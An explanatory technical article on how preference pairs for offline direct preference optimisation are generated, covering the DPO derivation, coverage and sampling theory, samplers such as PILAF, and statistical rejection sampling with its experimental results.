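# How comparison data is generated for offline direct preference optimisation: rejection sampling and other exploration strategies

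## What does offline DPO learn from, and where does exploration come in?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use human comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores responses roughly as people would. They then generate new responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards high scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function on the comparisons.

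In offline DPO, all the pairs exist before training starts, so the model learns only from responses that somebody chose to generate, keep and compare. Exploration here means making those choices deliberately, so that the data includes responses the model should learn about.

By late 2026 the leading laboratories put most of their effort into methods other than DPO. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces estimates that reinforcement learning and other post-training grew from 5% to 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026. DPO is a standard stage in open recipes such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists no DPO stage for 2026 models such as MiMo Flash v2 and GLM-5. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert calls DPO a path to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model".

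### The objective behind the loss

A language model gives every possible response y to a prompt x some probability. Seen this way, the model is a policy, written π(y|x). Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model: a pretrained model that has already learned from example answers. Suppose a reward r(x, y) measures how good a response is. A model trained for reward alone would drift towards whatever text scores highest, including text that exploits errors in the scoring. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference:

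maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the responses π generates for them. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses from π, and it equals zero when the two policies match. β sets how strongly the penalty keeps π close to π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

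This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms inside one average and divide by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]. Apart from a normalising constant, that is the KL divergence between π and a reweighted copy of the reference policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is the reweighted copy:

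π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to a rival's, by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, and a β near zero puts almost all the probability on the highest-reward response. For values in between, a response that π_ref almost never generates stays rare unless its reward is high enough to compensate.

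Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Both methods avoid computing it, RLHF by approaching the optimum through reinforcement learning and DPO by comparing responses two at a time.

### From rewards to pairs

The link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

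P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%.

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward term, β log Z(x), depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses, so it disappears from the difference. That leaves the probability of a human preference in terms of two policies, with no separate reward model. DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* and adjusts it until the observed labels become as likely as possible. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is:

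L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Training minimises the average of L over all pairs. Each term β log[π_θ / π_ref] acts as an implicit reward, which is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as fitting a logistic regression, a standard yes-or-no classifier, to preference data.

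Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on each pair is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering, so the step is larger when the model is more wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

When training starts on a pair with β = 0.1, π_θ equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 0.5. If, after some training, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 3, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The loss drops to 0.47 and the weight to 0.38, so the pair has less influence on the update than before. If training on other pairs had instead lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and raised the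 rejected one's by 10, the weight would be 0.88.

The DPO loss can improve even when both responses become less likely. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected one falls by 10, the margin is again 0.5 and the loss is again 0.47. Lambert shows this in a training run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses drifted down. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the pair contains no information about whether those are any good.

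### Five choices before training

The Bradley–Terry formula applies to any two responses to a prompt, whoever wrote them. The derivation of DPO therefore leaves the source of the pairs open, as Liu and colleagues point out, and whoever builds the dataset has to settle five things:

1. which prompts to use;
2. who writes the candidate responses (the reference policy, a stronger model, people);
3. how many candidates to generate for each prompt;
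4. which candidates to keep, and how to pair them;
5. who labels the pairs (people, a reward model, an LLM judge, or an automatic answer checker).

The table shows three versions. The middle column comes from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which built an offline dataset for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Choice | Rafailov and colleagues' outline | Xiong and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
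|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Any prompt set | A public set of dialogues about helpfulness | The prompts of the SFT data |
| Writer | The reference policy | A 3B fine-tuned model | A 770M SFT model |
| Candidates per prompt | 2 | 2 | 64 |
| Kept | Both | Both, after removal of low-quality responses | 8, by statistical rejection sampling |
| Labeller | People | A 13B reward model | An 11B ranking model trained on human comparisons |

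Practice often departs from the first column. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling from the reference policy, but they note that developers would rather reuse public datasets than pay for new labels, and those datasets may contain responses from quite different models. When the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, they fine-tune a substitute on the chosen responses and use it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the data.

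Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most popular datasets for DPO now contain synthetic preferences, in which a strong model rates other models' outputs. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, instead label each response by which model wrote it. The chosen responses come from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Lambert thinks the initial model and the data matter far more than which variant of the DPO loss a developer picks.

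### Why "offline" still allows generation

Xiong and colleagues define offline learning as learning without further human feedback. Under this definition, two of the three recipes above are offline even though they generate new responses, because a machine labels those responses. Xiong and colleagues treat human labels, but not generated text, as scarce, so a developer may train a reward model on an existing set of human comparisons, generate as many new responses as the computing budget allows, and let the reward model label them.

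It is not obvious why that should help, since the reward model has no information beyond the human comparisons it was trained on. Xiong and colleagues hypothesise that a reward model may learn to rank responses more accurately than a policy trained on the same number of examples. Liu and colleagues argue similarly that comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one. The labels are still often wrong. Liu and colleagues' ranking model was 73% accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries and 70% accurate on comparisons of assistant replies.

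Papers differ on what counts as offline. RAFT generates responses, ranks them with a fixed reward model and fine-tunes on the best. Xiong and colleagues call it offline because it uses no new human labels, while *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as online because the model generates its own training examples during training. Offline DPO meets both requirements because the pairs are complete before training begins and no new human labels are added. In online DPO, the current model writes new responses during training, and they are labelled immediately. Training in repeated rounds falls between the two, with developers training on one fixed batch and then using the improved model to generate the next.

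Data is on-policy if the model being trained, or a very recent copy of it, generated the responses, and off-policy otherwise. Offline data can be either. Pairs sampled from the reference policy are on-policy at the first training step, when the two models are identical, and become gradually more off-policy as the trained model diverges from the reference. Pairs from a public dataset of other models' responses are off-policy from the start.

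### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a target distribution that is hard to sample directly. One draws candidates from an easier distribution and accepts each with a probability chosen so that the accepted ones follow the target. Liu and colleagues use the term in this sense, with the SFT model as the easier distribution and an estimate of π* as the target.

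Most papers on language models use "rejection sampling" to mean a cruder procedure, which generates N candidates, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one or few. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the term as another name for this best-of-N procedure. The statistical procedure can accept a middling candidate, whereas best-of-N never does, although the two coincide as β approaches zero.

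The responses selected by rejection sampling need not be used in comparisons. In the Llama 3 recipe that Lambert and Timbers describe, rejection sampling selects good responses for supervised fine-tuning, and DPO follows as a separate step.

### How experiments measure the result

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge ranks a model's response above a baseline's. The judge may be a person or a language model. Baselines differ from paper to paper, so a 60% win rate in one paper may not be equivalent to 60% in another. For instance, Xiong and colleagues use their own offline DPO model as the baseline and count a tie as half a win.

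AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo's answers. A GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity with the baseline. The judge strongly favours long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

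Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same prompts for brevity or detail moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected score is still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved it from 23% to 29% for one 8-billion-parameter model by changing the requested answer length.

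The third measure is reward from a "gold" model, a fixed reward model that stands in for human judges. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to study how true quality changes when a language model is optimised for an imperfect score, because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then selected responses, or trained a language model, for high proxy reward. Gold reward rose at first and later fell, a pattern they call over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with larger models, taking a 70-billion-parameter model as gold and training proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

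A higher gold reward shows only that one reward model scores the responses higher, and the scores have no natural unit. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, a 13-billion-parameter gold model gave the SFT model an average score of 0.27 and offline DPO 2.15, which are meaningful only relative to each other. They also plot gold reward against KL divergence from the reference policy, because a method can score higher merely by letting the model move further from that policy.

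## Why does it matter which responses are compared?

Under idealised conditions, DPO reaches the same policy whatever distribution the pairs come from. The conditions are that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, every possible response has some chance of appearing in a pair, the data is unlimited, and the policy can give each response any probability. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove this in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They also prove that if preferences depart from Bradley–Terry, the solution depends on the sampling distribution.

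The proof is short. Write P_ij for the chance that people prefer response i to response j, μ_j for the chance that the sampler draws response j, and θ_i for the implicit reward of response i. At the minimum of the DPO loss, every response i satisfies:

Σ_j μ_j · P_ij = Σ_j μ_j · σ(θ_i − θ_j)

The left side is the true win rate of response i against a response drawn by the sampler. The right side is the win rate that the trained policy implies. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, setting the implicit rewards equal to the true rewards makes the two sides match term by term, whatever the weights μ_j. This minimum is unique up to adding the same constant to every reward. Conversely, if one solution works for every sampler, it must work for a sampler that draws almost only responses i and j, where the condition forces σ(θ_i − θ_j) to equal P_ij. The solution must therefore match every pair in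 this way, which is possible only if preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

This conflicts with a claim by Liu and colleagues, who write that maximum-likelihood estimation of the optimal policy "requires labeled preference pairs sampled from that policy". They treat the task as density estimation, which means learning a distribution from samples drawn from it. But DPO is a logistic regression, which does not need its pairs to come from any particular distribution. Similarly, a chemist can fit a dose–response curve to any reasonable spread of doses, although some spreads give a more precise curve.

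Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) show in *PILAF* that if the reward model has the right form and the pairs are varied enough to determine its parameters, the estimate converges to the truth under any sampling distribution. The sampling distribution then affects only the size and direction of the random error. Liu and colleagues' advice to sample from an estimate of the optimal policy may still be good, but if so, it must be because data is limited, preferences do not fit the model, or training generalises better from some pairs than from others.

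### Responses missing from the data

A response that never appears in a pair has no term of its own in the DPO loss, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) concludes that a gradient step leaves its probability unchanged, however good it is. If a response does appear, its probability rises when it wins more often than the current policy predicts, averaged over the responses it is compared with, and falls when it wins less often. At the start of training, the policy predicts 50% for every pair, so the first step raises the probability of responses that win more than half of their comparisons. A good response therefore becomes less likely at first if it is compared only with better ones.

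*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same one-step result and also describes the policies that minimise the loss. The loss depends only on the ratios of probabilities among covered responses. Suppose the data covers two responses, and one minimising policy gives them probabilities of 60% and 30%. A policy that gives them 2% and 1%, and spreads the other 97% over responses that nobody compared, has the same loss.

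Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this weakness to explain why RLHF can outperform DPO on the same human comparisons. They assume that the pairs come from π_ref, and they define global coverage as the condition that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) never exceeds a constant C for any policy π. If this condition holds and the implicit rewards match the true rewards with a mean squared error of ε on text from π_ref, DPO falls short of the best possible objective by at most a constant multiple of C·√ε. Without global coverage, a policy's implicit rewards can be just as accurate on text from π_ref while its objective is minus infinity, because the policy gives some probability to a response that π_ref never produces, which makes the KL penalty infinite.

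RLHF needs less coverage than offline DPO because it computes the KL penalty on new responses from the policy, so training penalises the policy for moving towards responses the data doesn't cover. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence from the reference policy stays below 2R/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. The data then has to cover only the policies within that distance of the reference. RLHF gets this advantage by generating new responses, which need no new human labels.

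The guarantees are loose for language models. A model normally gives every string at least a tiny probability, so C is finite, but it may be extremely large. The corresponding constant for RLHF is never larger than C, although Song and colleagues note that it can grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence.

They also tested the explanation by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unlabelled responses from the model being trained, while keeping the labelled pairs the same. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. The modified method still had a lower win rate on summarisation than full RLHF, so the missing penalty does not explain the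 whole difference.

Pan and colleagues' theorem is too strong as a literal description of a language model, because it assumes that training can change one response's probability without affecting any other's. Probabilities must add up to one, so an unseen response gains or loses probability when the probabilities of the covered ones change. A network also uses the same parameters for all its responses. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became more likely. With many pairs, these side effects accumulated and many chosen responses became less likely.

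Shared parameters can make up for responses missing from the comparison data. Song and colleagues invented 100 responses, each with 16 numerical features that determined its reward, and trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 50. The best response was not among those 50, yet DPO raised its probability while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. They then removed the shared features, so that nothing learned about one response carried over to another, and trained on half of a new set of 500 responses. The average probability of the unseen half rose, although DPO had no information about whether those responses were good.

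By extrapolating from comparisons, a model can learn to produce good responses that nobody sampled, but only if the compared responses vary in the qualities that make the unsampled ones good. If 200-word answers keep beating 300-word answers, the model may also come to favour 100-word answers, even though those comparisons contain no evidence that people would like answers that short.

### Limited data

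With a finite dataset, the choice of pairs determines how precisely DPO can estimate the rewards. Assume, as Xiong and colleagues do in their theory, that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the response. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the feature vectors of the two responses in a pair, and p the probability that the first one wins. Feng and colleagues' general formula for the information in a set of comparisons then becomes:

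Σ = average of p(1 − p) · (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

Σ is a matrix with one row and one column per feature. With n pairs, the covariance of the random error in the estimated weights is at most a constant times Σ⁻¹/n, so a larger Σ means a smaller error.

The first factor, p(1 − p), is largest when the responses are evenly matched. It is 0.25 when their rewards are equal, 0.20 when they differ by one point, and 0.045 when they differ by three. A comparison with a three-point gap therefore provides less than a fifth of the information of an even one, because its outcome is almost certain in advance. The second factor is larger when the responses have different features. Comparing two near-copies provides almost no information, even though they are evenly matched. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend pairs that are close in quality but differ in their effect on the model's parameters.

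The matrix also gives a coverage requirement that is easier to meet. Under the feature model, the differences between compared responses only need to span every feature direction. Xiong and colleagues complain that existing methods need data spread uniformly over all prompts and responses, which is impractical because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Fifty responses were enough in Song and colleagues' experiment because they spanned all 16 dimensions. But if every pair differed only in length, no amount of data would show how much people care about accuracy.

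The argument for comparing closely matched responses depends on labels being noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. That is plausible for human labels. But a reward model usually gives the same pair the same label every time, and its mistakes are probably mostly on close pairs, so the advice is less safe when a reward model does the labelling.

Some errors also matter more than others. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) shows that the trained policy falls short of the optimal policy by no more than an average error in the implicit reward differences, taken over pairs with one response from each policy. An error about text that neither policy is likely to generate adds almost nothing to this average. Shi and colleagues point out that this result gives another justification for Liu and colleagues' method. It is a better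 justification than the original because it makes pairs from the optimal policy useful for precision but not required.

### Preferences that do not fit Bradley–Terry

More data can make up for an inefficient choice of pairs, but it cannot remove the effect of sampling when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, no single set of rewards reproduces all the win rates, so DPO fits an approximation that gives more weight to the pairs sampled most often.

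The effect is easiest to calculate for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss in place of the logistic one. Chen and colleagues work from its exact solution:

π* ∝ π_ref · softmax(Pμ/β)

The score of response i is entry i of Pμ, which is the chance that response i beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution. The softmax function exponentiates each score and rescales the results to add up to one.

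Suppose people prefer response 1 to response 2 in 60% of comparisons, response 1 to response 3 in 55%, and response 2 to response 3 in 95%. These preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, under which the 60% and 95% figures would imply that people prefer response 1 to response 3 in 97% of comparisons.

If the sampler draws all three responses equally often, response 1 scores (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.55)/3 = 0.55, where 0.50 is its chance of beating a copy of itself. The table compares this with a sampler that draws the responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The reference policy is uniform and β is 0.1.

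| | Uniform sampling | 60%, 30%, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Score of response 1 | 0.550 | 0.535 |
| Score of response 2 | 0.617 | 0.485 |
| Score of response 3 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| Probabilities after IPO | 32.7%, 63.6%, 3.7% | 57.4%, 34.8%, 7.8% |
| Chance that 1 beats 2, as implied by DPO (true value 60%) | 43% | 55% |

Response 2 ranks first under uniform sampling because a third of its opponents are response 3, which it nearly always beats. Sampling response 3 less often removes most of that advantage, so response 1 ranks first instead.

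DPO has no such closed form, but under the condition at the start of this section, DPO ranks the implicit rewards by the same scores, so the order reverses in the same way. The last row of the table comes from solving that condition numerically. Under uniform sampling, DPO makes response 2 about 19 times as probable as response 1, although most people prefer response 1. Under the other sampler, it makes response 1 about 8 times as probable as response 2.

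Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution lets IPO rank an overall winner first for every set of preferences. For any particular set with an overall winner, some distribution does, and the ones in their proof give more weight to the responses people prefer. This is a further argument for sampling good responses, but choosing the distribution requires already knowing something about the preferences. There are also preferences that run consistently from best to worst for which no distribution lets IPO reproduce the full ranking.

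It is not clear how often such reversals happen. They cannot happen when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if people prefer i to j and j to k, they prefer i to k at least as strongly as they prefer either of those. The example breaks this rule because response 1 beats response 3 only 55% of the time. Chen and colleagues built small preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, by comparing each pair of responses on one randomly chosen quality. After filtering, they had 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 with cycles, such as i preferred to j, j to k, and k to i. These counts suggest that serious violations are uncommon, but they are only a rough guide because of the filtering and the artificial way the tables were built.

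Even when sampling cannot change the ranking of responses, it can change how concentrated the policy becomes. Chen and colleagues show that, under strongly transitive preferences and a further condition, sampling better responses more often widens the gaps between responses in IPO's policy. The further condition holds among the good responses when there are a few of them and they are much better than a long tail of bad ones.

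Suppose preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model and three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and −3. The two good responses each beat the bad one at least 98% of the time, so comparisons with it barely distinguish between them. With uniform sampling, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, IPO makes the best response 4.8 times as probable as the second. If the sampler instead draws the bad response 10% of the time and each good response 45% of the time, the factor rises to 8.1. The policy then discriminates better between the good responses, but its output is less diverse, which matters more if it also generates the next batch of candidates.

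DPO would produce the same policy under both samplers in this example, because the preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly. For preferences that do not fit, Chen and colleagues have a weaker result about DPO. A small shift towards uniform sampling, or towards the lowest-ranked response, reduces a weighted average of the gaps between responses.

### How sampling affects learning speed

Sampling can also change how many training steps DPO needs. Shi and colleagues isolate this effect by assuming Bradley–Terry preferences, a separate adjustable score for each response, and exact gradients, so that every sampler leads to the same policy. When the sampler draws responses uniformly, the largest error in any implicit reward difference is at most 0.588^T after T steps. With a mixed sampler they designed, it is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. They also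 prove that uniform sampling cannot achieve this faster type of convergence in a case with three responses.

The difference comes from the shape of the sigmoid function σ. DPO's update for a pair is proportional to σ(true reward gap) − σ(implicit reward gap). The sigmoid is nearly flat where the gap is large, so an error there produces only a weak correction. The mixed sampler compensates by drawing pairs with large implicit reward gaps more often. It draws some pairs uniformly and others by favouring high implicit reward for one response and low implicit reward for the other. Together, these draws give a pair with implicit reward gap z a weight proportional to 2 + e^z + e^(−z), which is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's slope at z.

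This result differs from the advice to compare evenly matched responses because the two rest on different assumptions. With exact gradients there is no label noise, so the only problem with a lopsided pair is its weak update, which can be solved by drawing the pair more often. With real labels, each lopsided comparison also provides little information. When Shi and colleagues add noise to the gradients, they can guarantee only the slower type of convergence for a version of the mixed sampler, and only down to an error level set by the noise.

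Feng and colleagues derive almost the same sampler from a different requirement, that the pairs make the DPO gradient point in the same direction as the gradient of the true RLHF objective. Half the time, their method, PILAF, draws both responses from the current policy. The other half, it draws one response from a policy that exaggerates the current policy's differences from the reference, and one from a policy that is slightly closer to the reference. If h and h_ref are the raw next-token scores of the current policy and the reference, the first of these policies uses (1 + β)h − βh_ref and the second uses (1 − β)h + βh_ref. Since half of the pairs require running both models, generation takes about 1.5 times as much compute as usual.

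Their theory bounds the shortfall in the objective by a multiple of d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. In their own experiment, with 8 billion parameters and 161,000 prompts, d/n is about 50,000, so the bound guarantees nothing at that scale. The experiment is better evidence. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on dialogue prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human labellers. They compared samplers in a second round of DPO, starting from the same first-round model:

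| Sampler | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 |
| Best and worst of 8 by DPO's implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.9 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 |

PILAF matched the other samplers' final reward with about 40% less training. The experiment in the third row also used a modified DPO loss, so its result does not isolate the effect of sampling.

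Shi and colleagues found smaller gains over ordinary on-policy sampling. After three rounds on a safety dataset, their method beat the reference model on 80.7% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% for on-policy DPO and 73.3% for DPO on pairs from the reference policy. On a second dataset, the win rates were 84.4% for their method and 83.5% for on-policy DPO, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. In both papers, the reward model that labelled the pairs also graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to that model.

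Neither sampler helps with a single offline batch drawn before training. The policy and the reference are still identical then, so any mixture of the two is the same as either one, and PILAF reduces to ordinary sampling.

Best-of-N selection works on a first batch because it needs only a scorer. Kim and colleagues analyse it in a toy model where each response is a single number and the reward falls with that number's squared distance from a target. When the policy is far from the target, pairing the best of several samples with one random sample increases the curvature of the loss, which generally speeds up learning. Close to the target, this pairing reduces the curvature to at most three-quarters of its usual value.

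Another test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The chosen responses were replaced with the model's own highest-scoring samples, and the model trained on the new pairs won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. After a second round of replacement and training, it won 58.6%. The replacements changed the quality of the chosen responses as well as the speed of learning, and the second round added more training, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from faster learning.

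## How does statistical rejection sampling select responses?

Liu and colleagues proposed statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) to train models with DPO on responses that approximately follow the optimal policy π*. DPO does not strictly need pairs from π*, so the case for RSO depends mostly on whether it produces better models.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a reward model on human comparisons.
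2. Generate 64 candidates for each prompt with the SFT model.
3. Score every candidate with the reward model.
4. Keep 8 of them by statistical rejection sampling.
5. Shuffle the 8 into 4 pairs and let the reward model label the better response in each.
6. Train the SFT model on the labelled pairs with the DPO loss.

### Scoring the candidates

The reward model in this method is T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter text-to-text model from Google. It takes a prompt and two responses, A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. The probability it gives to "A" estimates the chance that people prefer A. Liu and colleagues randomly swap the order of the responses during training so that the model does not learn to favour one position.

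Rejection sampling needs an individual score for each response, which the Bradley–Terry model provides. The baseline is a randomly chosen response from the SFT model, and its reward is set to zero. A response that beats the baseline with probability p then has a reward of log(p/(1 − p)), so one that wins 88% of the time has a reward of about 2.

The choice of baseline matters because a real ranking model does not follow Bradley–Terry exactly. If it did, a different baseline would add the same constant to every reward. Against a very bad baseline, one candidate might win with probability 99% and another with 99.9%. That small difference in probability is a gap of 2.3 in reward, which makes the first candidate about 100 times less likely to pass the selection described below.

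### The acceptance rule

Suppose one can draw from a distribution p but wants samples from another distribution q. Rejection sampling starts with a constant M large enough that M·p(y) is at least q(y) for every y. One draws y from p and accepts it with probability q(y)/(M·p(y)). The chance of drawing a particular y and then accepting it is p(y) · q(y)/(M·p(y)) = q(y)/M. This is proportional to q(y), so the accepted samples follow q. The share of draws accepted is 1/M.

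In RSO, p is the SFT model π_ref and q is π*. The formula for the optimal policy gives their ratio:

π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The ratio is largest for the response with the highest reward, r_max, so the smallest valid M is exp(r_max/β)/Z(x). Dividing the ratio by M gives the acceptance rule:

P(accept y) = exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β)

Z(x) cancels, so the rule depends only on the rewards and β. The true r_max is the highest reward of any possible response, which nobody knows, so Liu and colleagues use the highest reward among the candidates.

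The algorithm goes through the pool in passes. For each candidate, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the candidate if its acceptance probability is higher than that number. After each pass, it removes the accepted candidates, recalculates r_max from those that remain, and starts again. It stops as soon as it has 8 responses. The best remaining candidate has an acceptance probability of 1, so every complete pass accepts at least one response.

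The table shows the acceptance probabilities in a first pass over five candidates, for three values of β.

| Reward | β = 5 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.05 | almost 0 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

With β = 0.5, the first pass accepts 1.6 candidates on average. If it accepts those with rewards of 2 and 1, the highest remaining reward is 1.5, and the second pass accepts the candidates with rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 with probabilities of 1, 0.14 and 0.05.

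With a very large β, the algorithm accepts nearly every candidate, which amounts to plain sampling from the SFT model. With β near zero, each pass accepts only the top remaining candidate, so the algorithm selects the 8 highest-scoring responses out of 64, as best-of-N selection would. Liu and colleagues recommend a small β when the reward model is accurate and robust, and a larger one otherwise.

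Liu and colleagues prove that the accepted responses follow π* as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With 64 candidates the match is only approximate, because the algorithm can't select anything better than the best of the 64 and always keeps an eighth of them, even when fewer should be accepted. The candidates also don't quite follow π_ref, because Liu and colleagues sample them at a temperature of 0.7 and allow only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Both settings favour more probable text.

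A larger departure from the theory is the use of two values of β, 0.5 for accepting candidates and 0.05 in the DPO loss. At 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to a rival by about 7. At 0.05, the factor is about 485 million. The pairs therefore come from a moderately improved version of the SFT model, which is much closer to the SFT model than the loss's formal target policy is.

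Liu and colleagues report that generating and ranking responses took less than 10% of total training time, partly because each prompt goes through this stage only once, while DPO may train on the pairs several times. For each prompt, RSO generates 64 responses, then makes 63 comparisons to score them and 4 more to label the pairs. Each comparison requires only one output token.

### Results on summaries and dialogue

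The main experiments used a T5-large policy with 770 million parameters and two tasks. In Reddit TL;DR, the model summarises forum posts. In Anthropic HH, it continues a conversation as a helpful assistant. Liu and colleagues compared three sources of pairs:

- "direct": the existing human comparisons of other models' responses;
- "sft-sample-rank": responses from the SFT model, labelled by the ranking model;
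- "rso-sample-rank": responses selected by rejection sampling, labelled by the ranking model.

The table gives the win rates of models trained with the DPO loss against the reference answers in the SFT data. The proxy is the ranking model that labelled the pairs. The gold model is a PaLM 2-S trained on the same human comparisons. AutoSxS is a larger language model, PaLM 2-L, prompted with a few worked examples. It judges each pair of responses eight times, four of them with the order reversed.

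| Task | Source of pairs | Proxy | Gold | AutoSxS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | direct | 84.35% | 76.09% | 67.72% |
| TL;DR | sft-sample-rank | 88.63% | 78.14% | 69.02% |
| TL;DR | rso-sample-rank | 92.37% | 82.22% | 71.86% |
| HH | direct | 51.63% | 36.13% | 24.01% |
| HH | sft-sample-rank | 85.09% | 58.65% | 39.56% |
| HH | rso-sample-rank | 86.94% | 59.15% | 40.98% |

On HH, nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing the human pairs with the SFT model's own responses and machine labels. That change adds 15.6 points of AutoSxS, and rejection sampling adds another 1.4. On TL;DR, the total gain is only 4.1 points, and rejection sampling provides 2.8 of them.

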